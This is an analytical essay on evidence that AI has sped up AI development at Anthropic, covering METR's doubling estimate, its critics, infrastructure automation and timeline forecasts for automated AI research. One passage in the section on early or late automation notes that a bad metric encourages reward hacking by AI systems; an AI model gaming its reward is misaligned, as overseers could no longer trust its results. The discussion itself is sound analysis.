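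The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. That estimate compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

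Unreleased models made the change easier to see. Anthropic's system card (a safety and capability report) for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate.

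METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before progress sped up, so it could explain the change only if it had started to grow faster.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The timing supports METR's view, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

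Staff described this mostly as AI assistance, with some early signs of autonomous work. The share of autonomous work has grown quickly. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, by which Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

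### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval leaves out some important uncertainty. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fit the data about equally well.

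Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests.

The philosopher Toby Ord also got 1.4, but with a different method. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

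METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated real effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

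More recently, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for under 50% of the acceleration. Tadepalli had checked it against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced it was real. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but companies also use computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments.

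Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55, so if labor and computing power grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company may buy more chips only because AI has made its researchers more productive. Whether to credit AI with the effect of those chips depends on the question.

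When testing the claim that AI can't speed up development at all, AI's exact share of the increase matters less than whether its contribution is clearly above zero. The table assumes AI caused a fixed share of the increase and shows the pace that AI alone would have produced.

| Acceleration since October 2025 | Pace if AI caused 80% of the increase | Pace if AI caused 44% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
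| 1.9 times (METR's main analysis) | 1.72 times | 1.40 times |
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 1.32 times | 1.18 times |
| 1.1 times (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.08 times | 1.04 times |

Only the speedup in the bottom row would be too small to notice, and that estimate uses the least favorable benchmark assumption and only the benchmark data. METR's interviews and unpublished evidence suggest a larger effect, so AI has very probably sped up Anthropic's progress by at least a fifth, and perhaps by much more.

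### What the public can't see about infrastructure

METR had data on improvements in compute utilization and inference efficiency, which are the most direct measures of what infrastructure engineers achieve. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AI sped up Anthropic mainly by helping researchers test ideas or by getting more work out of its chips.

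Higher utilization alone probably couldn't explain a doubling. If Anthropic's training compute was already going to grow fivefold in a year, and better engineering also raised MFU from 40% to 60%, usable training compute would grow 7.5-fold. That is 25% faster on a logarithmic scale (ln 7.5 / ln 5 = 1.25). If larger training runs account for about a third of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be about 8% faster.

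By Greenblatt's rule, the extra computing power for experiments also makes research 1.2 times as fast, which adds about another 13%. So a large gain in utilization might speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is useful but far from 1.9. More efficient inference could speed up progress further by letting Anthropic run more AI agents on the same chips, and the limit on that gain is much less clear.

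It seems unlikely that AI has already taken over infrastructure engineering at Anthropic without the public knowing, because staff told METR that AI mainly assists people. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic wrote that the model doesn't seem close to able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. That doesn't rule out replacing one team, but infrastructure includes some of the engineering that is hardest to hand over to AI.

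Anthropic's experience is therefore strong evidence against reading (a), that AI can't speed up AI development until it has automated infrastructure engineering. It could still be true that AI has to *help* infrastructure engineers a good deal before development can go twice as fast. Claude already gives them that kind of help, so nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would develop AI if AI had improved everything except infrastructure.

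The assessment also bears on reading (b), that human work slows or caps the acceleration. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. An overloaded infrastructure team would probably have shown up as a shortage of usable computing power, so this is mild evidence that human infrastructure work isn't about to stop the acceleration. The evidence is only mild because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding also doesn't show how much faster Anthropic would be if AI did all of its infrastructure work.

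### Anthropic's response

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it's hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That reasoning would apply especially well to infrastructure, since a competitor could copy a better way of using chips.

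McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks," including where the company stood against its safety policy. One threshold in that policy is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version and concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

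Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock offering that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing doesn't identify those models or give a number for the expected acceleration. In a November 30 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described new safety measures, including a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model. The promised analysis doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

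### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. Engineers usually set the goal and review the result.

In one example from infrastructure work, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

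The case shows that AI can handle at least some live incidents on large clusters, which the published research on AI for infrastructure hardly covers. But an engineer still decided to put Claude on the problem, and the case was favorable because the fault appeared in thousands of jobs and Claude could reproduce it reliably. The rare crashes during OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run were much harder to reproduce.

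In April 2026, Claude also shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work. Without AI, probably nobody would have done it, so it's better evidence of what Claude can do than of how much time Anthropic saved.

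As AI writes more code, checking it has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes as well, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. They would have missed the rest, which helps explain why people still review changes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, though the slow step is human review of code in general rather than infrastructure engineering.

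AI can speed up some research without changing the infrastructure. In one project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent roughly a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Researchers depend most on infrastructure engineers when testing ideas at that scale.

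Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course in a real research session and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

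### The 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives each new model the same infrastructure task of making a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result must pass fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original program 4 times faster.

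This is part of infrastructure engineering, and the improvement within a year is very large. But Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is and doesn't mean that real training could run 52 times faster. If the optimized program does the same arithmetic in the same number format, the original used at most about 2% of the hardware's peak speed (1/52 = 1.9%). A large training run that already uses 40% could get only about twice as fast. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a person given several weeks might achieve much more than a 4-fold speedup.

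The test measures performance tuning when the goal is clear and the feedback is quick. It doesn't test whether Claude can keep a job running when hardware fails, connect thousands of chips, notice a small numerical error that harms a model after weeks of training, or decide which slow program is worth fixing.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code without assessing their quality. Even if every line were as useful as before, research would not be eight times as fast, because researchers also have to think, read results and talk to each other.

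In July 2026, Kwa used the same data to estimate how much more researchers get done. Suppose coding used to take a share β of researchers' time, and AI has multiplied their code output by M without helping with anything else. In the simplest model, their total output rises by a factor of

M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, this is √8, or about 2.83. It only varies between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

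The estimated rise in researcher output depends heavily on what the extra code is worth. If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, output rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between about 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and researcher output then rises by a factor of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate, which accounts for all this, is a factor of about 2.5.

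The company speeds up less than its researchers do because their experiments still need computing power. By Greenblatt's rule, if researchers get 2.83 times as much done and computing power stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). For research to go twice as fast, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. Kwa suggests this is why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling, even though its engineers were writing much more code.

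Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speedup from AI in 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. That range wasn't unreasonable given the data available. If the amount of useful code had grown only 2.5-fold, as Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested, the same two formulas would give a researcher uplift of 1.6 and a research speedup of 1.3. After METR's assessment, Greenblatt admitted having been seriously wrong.

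Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, employees in informal Slack polls put the average at about 12 times with the strongest internal model. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people voted with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. In the early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

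METR's main result gives a rough check on these surveys. If AI alone raised the pace of progress to 1.72 times its old level, and two thirds of progress comes from research rather than larger training runs, research would be about 2.1 times as fast as before. By Greenblatt's rule, staff would have to be about 3.8 times as productive to achieve that. If they were really 12 times as productive, research would be 3.9 times as fast and overall progress almost 3 times as fast, which is close to the top of the range that METR finds plausible. The surveys could still be partly right if the newest models haven't yet had time to affect the benchmark scores.

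| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training-code test, April 2026 | 52 times | Speed of one small program |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Staff's impression of their own productivity |
| Code merged, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code per engineer |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Staff's impression of their own output |
| Kwa's estimate, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 times | Useful output per researcher |
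| METR's main analysis, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Pace at which models improve, from all causes |

### OpenAI and Google

Evidence from the other leading companies is harder to compare with METR's. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its pretrained models over time, which had improved, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed that other companies publish the same figures to help track the pace of development. Such a trend could show that pretraining is improving faster, but not how much of the speedup comes from AI's help rather than larger clusters, better data or more staff.

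OpenAI has increased the research computing it uses to run coding models a hundredfold, which shows how much its staff rely on AI but doesn't measure how much faster they work. The company also says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* from The Indian Express. This suggests that people still direct OpenAI's research, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up that research.

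Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September 2026 that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). His remark is too vague to compare with a number like 1.9. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is much more specific, but it's the effect of a single kernel, so it's weak evidence of how much AI speeds up Google's research as a whole.

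## What do forecasters expect, and how do they treat infrastructure work?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI development now range from 2027 to around 2040. Most forecasters count infrastructure engineering as part of coding, and expect AI to automate coding before it can choose research directions as well as the best people. The most detailed forecasts don't treat infrastructure as a large separate hurdle. Several assume that usable computing power will keep growing.

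### What researchers expected in 2024

In *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI could automate. All eight expected automation over the next five years to center on writing and debugging code, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

Among infrastructure tasks, Owen rated monitoring training runs as easier to automate because much of it is repetitive, but listed performance engineering and organizing distributed training as "unclear." Distributed training depends on many details that don't appear in models' training data, and Owen couldn't tell how serious an obstacle that would be. Two of the researchers stressed how important this work is, but nobody proposed a concrete way to test AI on it.

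The interviewees were broadly right that AI would automate engineering before idea generation, but most underestimated the pace. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound, while Kwa's central estimate of the gain for Anthropic's researchers is now a factor of about 2.5. The two most optimistic interviewees expected agents to run experiments from a plain description by 2029, and Claude already does a good deal of this.

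Kernels turned out to be easier to automate than the rating "unclear" suggested, since GPT-6 Astra now writes kernels that beat expert versions. Whether AI can automate distributed training is still unclear, partly because public tests of AI rarely use more than a few machines.

### Infrastructure as a small part of coding

*AI 2027* predicts a superhuman coder before a superhuman researcher. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing power. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's area, but not deciding which experiments to run.

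The speed requirement is very hard to meet in infrastructure work, because some tasks consist largely of waiting for machines. If an engineer needs four hours to fix a fault, including half an hour of test runs on the cluster, an AI that did everything else instantly would be only 8 times as fast. The definition uses an average, so an AI could make up for this by working much faster on other tasks.

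One of the forecasting methods starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks such as speeding up PyTorch code, and estimates how much more progress AI would need after scoring very high on it. The table gives the median estimates, including those from the forecasting company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
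| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The gaps for projects that depend on each other, such as a large training pipeline, and for specialized skills come closest to infrastructure engineering. Together they make up only about 5–7% of each column. Lifland and Jurkovic kept them small because an AI that could already handle long tasks in large codebases would have most of the necessary skills. Jurkovic also thought that training a model for a company's particular work wasn't difficult.

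Other rows may cover much of the difficulty of infrastructure work, though. Fixing a training framework means working in a large codebase, often without a test that can detect the fault. FutureSearch expected closing those two gaps to take 29 months of progress in total, while Lifland expected 9 and Jurkovic expected 6. At twice the 2024 pace, 29 months of progress would take a little under 15 months.

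In these forecasts, AI also starts to speed up development before it automates infrastructure work, which is a step toward the larger speedups. Jurkovic guessed that algorithms would be improving 5–60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI reached the high RE-Bench score, well before it could do all coding. The superhuman coder would then raise the speedup to 5.5 times by Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times by Lifland's.

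### Computing power as an outside input

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, introduced a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. It can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to work 30 times as fast. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, also needs research taste, or skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

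With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in about 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Infrastructure engineers are part of the coding staff, so the model includes their work but has no separate category for them.

That omission matters because the model treats computing power as a separate input whose growth rate the forecasters choose. As AI makes coding faster, a shortage of computing power for experiments increasingly limits research, and further coding gains help less. Unlike most coding, work on kernels and utilization relieves that shortage.

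METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, shows the problem more clearly because it has only eight parameters. Its main equation for the growth of software efficiency S is

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is the number of human staff, f is the share of tasks AI can do, and C is the company's physical computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so each of those tasks gets L ÷ (1 − f) of their labor.

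Suppose engineers raise MFU from 40% to 60%. If this counts as 1.5 times as much computing power, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.3, using values near the middle of Kwa's ranges (ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65). If it counts as a 1.5-fold gain in software efficiency, the best AI becomes more capable, but software efficiency grows about a quarter more slowly afterward because, in the model, each gain makes the next one harder. The equation has no term for software that lets the same chips run more experiments, so it probably understates the value of infrastructure work.

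Kwa also assumes that AI never automates everything and that no kind of task can make up for another. Even so, the model's median date for over 99% automation is late 2032. If the last 1% were faults on large clusters, the model would in effect treat the whole staff as working on them, although most researchers couldn't do that job. But growth in the model comes more from computing power than from labor. With the same middle values, multiplying labor by 100 raises research output only about 2.6-fold.

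The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Infrastructure work could make the curve flatten near the end if unusually many of its tasks are hard for AI. Kwa's calculations give later dates when automation is slower, but don't identify which tasks would slow it.

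In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the uplift is U now and the amount above 1 doubles every d months, the time until it reaches the Automated Coder's level A is

d × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, d = 5 and A = 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. This forecast implies a good deal of infrastructure automation. If infrastructure makes up 20% of coding, the overall uplift can't reach 20 unless AI makes infrastructure coding at least 4 times as fast, even if all other coding takes no time. If AI didn't speed up infrastructure coding at all, the overall uplift couldn't exceed 5.

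### How the dates have moved

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August, he moved it to November 2027, while Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's median isn't a precise estimate, since it moved by two years within eight months, although both revisions made it earlier.

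The biggest revision followed METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

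Their methods don't all give the same date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives mid- to late 2027, extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI automates gives late 2027. An average can rise while a few tasks barely improve, so the last method is weak evidence about the hardest infrastructure work.

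In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows development. He notes that people often describe research taste as the main limit. If they are right, humans will stay useful mainly for their better ideas rather than for knowing how to run a cluster.

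### Clark, Patel, Lambert and Erdil

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the strongest claim about engineering. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he put the chance of AI development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor.

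Clark's evidence for this includes large gains on tests of coding and of reproducing published results. On CORE-Bench, which requires AI to run a paper's code and answer questions about the output, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark treats kernels as a separate piece of evidence, but adds that they are "unusually amenable" to automation because the results are easy to check. None of Clark's examples tests whether AI can keep a large cluster running, so the evidence does not cover "all of AI engineering."

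Clark expects AI to advance without many brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from taking a system that works, scaling it up, fixing what breaks and scaling again. On this view, infrastructure engineering is central to AI progress, but that progress is also easier to automate if AI can do the fixing.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this limitation matters even less in AI research, where companies mainly care whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train, and don't need a new theory to explain why.

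Nathan Lambert disagreed with this kind of argument in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*. Lambert accepted that getting the most arithmetic out of NVIDIA's GPUs and processing more training text are problems with clear measurements, but didn't think they limited progress. Researchers also have to examine data, build intuitions and risk large training runs on ideas they can't fully justify. By this reasoning, AI could automate much of infrastructure engineering without progress accelerating rapidly.

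Lambert expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and METR's findings at Anthropic now count against that. The point about data has held up better. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than model design did. But Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Lambert, because the main improvements were better ways to filter data and generate synthetic data, which are jobs for machine learning researchers and so potentially for AI.

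The researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical of a rapid takeover. In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

Forethought's threshold for full automation isn't a forecast with a date, but it too includes infrastructure by definition.

| Date | Forecaster | Expectation | Place of infrastructure |
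|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Owen's interviewees | Within five years, anything from modest help to automating half or more of some people's work | Separate tasks, some easy and some unclear |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic, with FutureSearch | Superhuman coder: medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033 | Part of coding, with small extra gaps |
| 2025 | Lambert, in Interconnects | No autonomous takeoff for at least a few years | Measurable, but not the main limit |
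| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman coder: model median of about 2032 | Part of coding |
| February 2026 | Kwa, for METR | Over 99% automation of AI research and development: median of late 2032 | No separate treatment |
| May 2026 | Clark | 60% or more for AI development without humans by the end of 2028 | Part of engineering, with kernels as separate evidence |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder: medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Part of coding |
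| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Part of what the researcher must automate |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027: somewhat under 50% | Research taste gets more attention |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years | Argues from AI research as a whole |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation: median of 2040 | Included by definition |
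| No date | Forethought | A threshold for full automation | Included by definition |

The dates aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ. For example, an Automated Coder doesn't need research taste, and a company could reach that milestone while still finding a few human engineers useful.

### Early or late?

AI might automate infrastructure work early because so much of it can be measured, such as how fast a kernel runs or how many tokens a cluster processes per second. Models can therefore learn by trial and error, and a company can recognize a good result without trusting the AI's judgment. One critic told Patel that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since a bad metric encourages reward hacking. Engineers already have good metrics for speed, although they still have to close loopholes.

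Infrastructure work also brings large, immediate benefits, so companies have a strong reason to train models for it on their private code and incident records. Jurkovic expected AI to perform best on tasks relevant to AI research, which would make it easier to specialize models this way.

The argument for late automation starts with how slow and expensive it is to test changes on a full cluster. FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. An agent couldn't test that often on a full cluster. If restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes 10 minutes, it can try at most six changes an hour, and at $3 per GPU-hour, each restart would use $50,000 of computing time. Agents would need to learn to reason more carefully between tests, or to find the same fault on a smaller system.

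Tests with clear scoring may also make AI look more capable than it is on real work. Jurkovic compared METR's cleaner and messier tasks and found that AI reached the same success rate later on the messier ones, by about 7 months for long tasks and 15 months for short ones. These estimates come from only a few models, and the success rate on the long, messy tasks was 10%.

Naam makes a similar argument from newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. According to Naam, records from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of the tasks AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on task length. But it doesn't contradict METR's finding of a faster pace, because an AI that reliably does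 many short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. An engineer may know that a certain switch malfunctions after an upgrade, or that an alarming chart usually doesn't indicate a problem, without having written it down. Companies could record more of this knowledge, and an agent that watches every incident would eventually see more cases than any one engineer. But when a fault appears only at a new scale, there are no earlier cases to learn from.

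Both sides are probably right about different parts of the job. Automation of kernel work has come early, and routine monitoring may follow. Diagnosing rare faults on the largest clusters will probably be automated late, perhaps after AI has become good at much of ordinary research. A forecast that treats infrastructure as a single category can't show these differences in timing.

### How the order changes the pace

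The order affects when the speedup arrives more than how large it finally becomes. Suppose infrastructure makes up 20% of the labor, people can move freely between jobs, and AI eventually makes every kind of work 10 times as fast. Suppose also that automating infrastructure raises MFU from 40% to 60%. Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and computing power then gives these research speeds:

| What AI speeds up first | After the first step | After both steps |
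|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Everything else | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |

If AI automated infrastructure work first, the early gain would be small, and much of it would come from getting more computation out of the chips, so progress might look unimpressive for a while. But once AI learned to do the other work, research would go over three times as fast as before, with no human infrastructure team slowing it down.

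If infrastructure engineering is automated last, research first doubles in speed, and then the human engineers become a serious constraint. Automating their work would roughly double the speed again. Anyone who extrapolated from the slow period between the two speedups would underestimate the second.

Faster research would also shorten that slow period. Suppose AI needed two more years of progress, at the original pace, to take over infrastructure. If research contributes two thirds of AI progress and becomes twice as fast, overall progress is 1.67 times as fast, so the two years shrink to about 14 months. They would shrink less if faster research didn't help with the remaining obstacle, such as having to wait for a larger cluster before new faults appear.

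### The precondition claim as an argument

The strongest claim is that AI models must master GPUs, interconnects and compilers for scaling to continue at all. A forecast in which coding comes before research doesn't imply this, since the order could simply reflect which skills AI finds easier. The following argument is a reconstruction from the premises the claim needs, rather than any one forecaster's position:

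1. AI progress depends on larger training runs and more experiments.
2. Each increase in scale, and each new chip or model design, breaks something in the infrastructure.
3. The repairs will eventually outgrow what people can do, even with conventional automation and AI assistance.
4. Companies can't avoid enough of the repairs by simplifying their hardware or finding more efficient algorithms.

If all four premises are true, scaling stops unless AI takes over the fixing. Clark's account of progress as a cycle of scaling and fixing supports the first two, as do Meta's problems beyond 32,000 GPUs. Neither shows that AI has to do the fixing without people.

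The third premise is much more doubtful at today's pace, because human teams have kept training runs growing. It becomes more plausible if AI speeds up everything else. A team that now handles four major changes of chip or model design a year would face forty if research went 10 times as fast. If AI assistance made the engineers 3 times as productive, they could handle twelve, and the company would have to skip the rest or let AI manage them alone. Skipping them would slow progress but not stop it, because the company could keep scaling on familiar chips and designs, as Google has done by keeping the basic layout of its training TPUs for five generations.

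Evidence that algorithms have become far more efficient also counts against the fourth premise. The most direct support for the whole argument would be a company that had working chips and the electricity to run them, but couldn't use them for larger training runs because its engineers, even with AI's help, couldn't make the system work.
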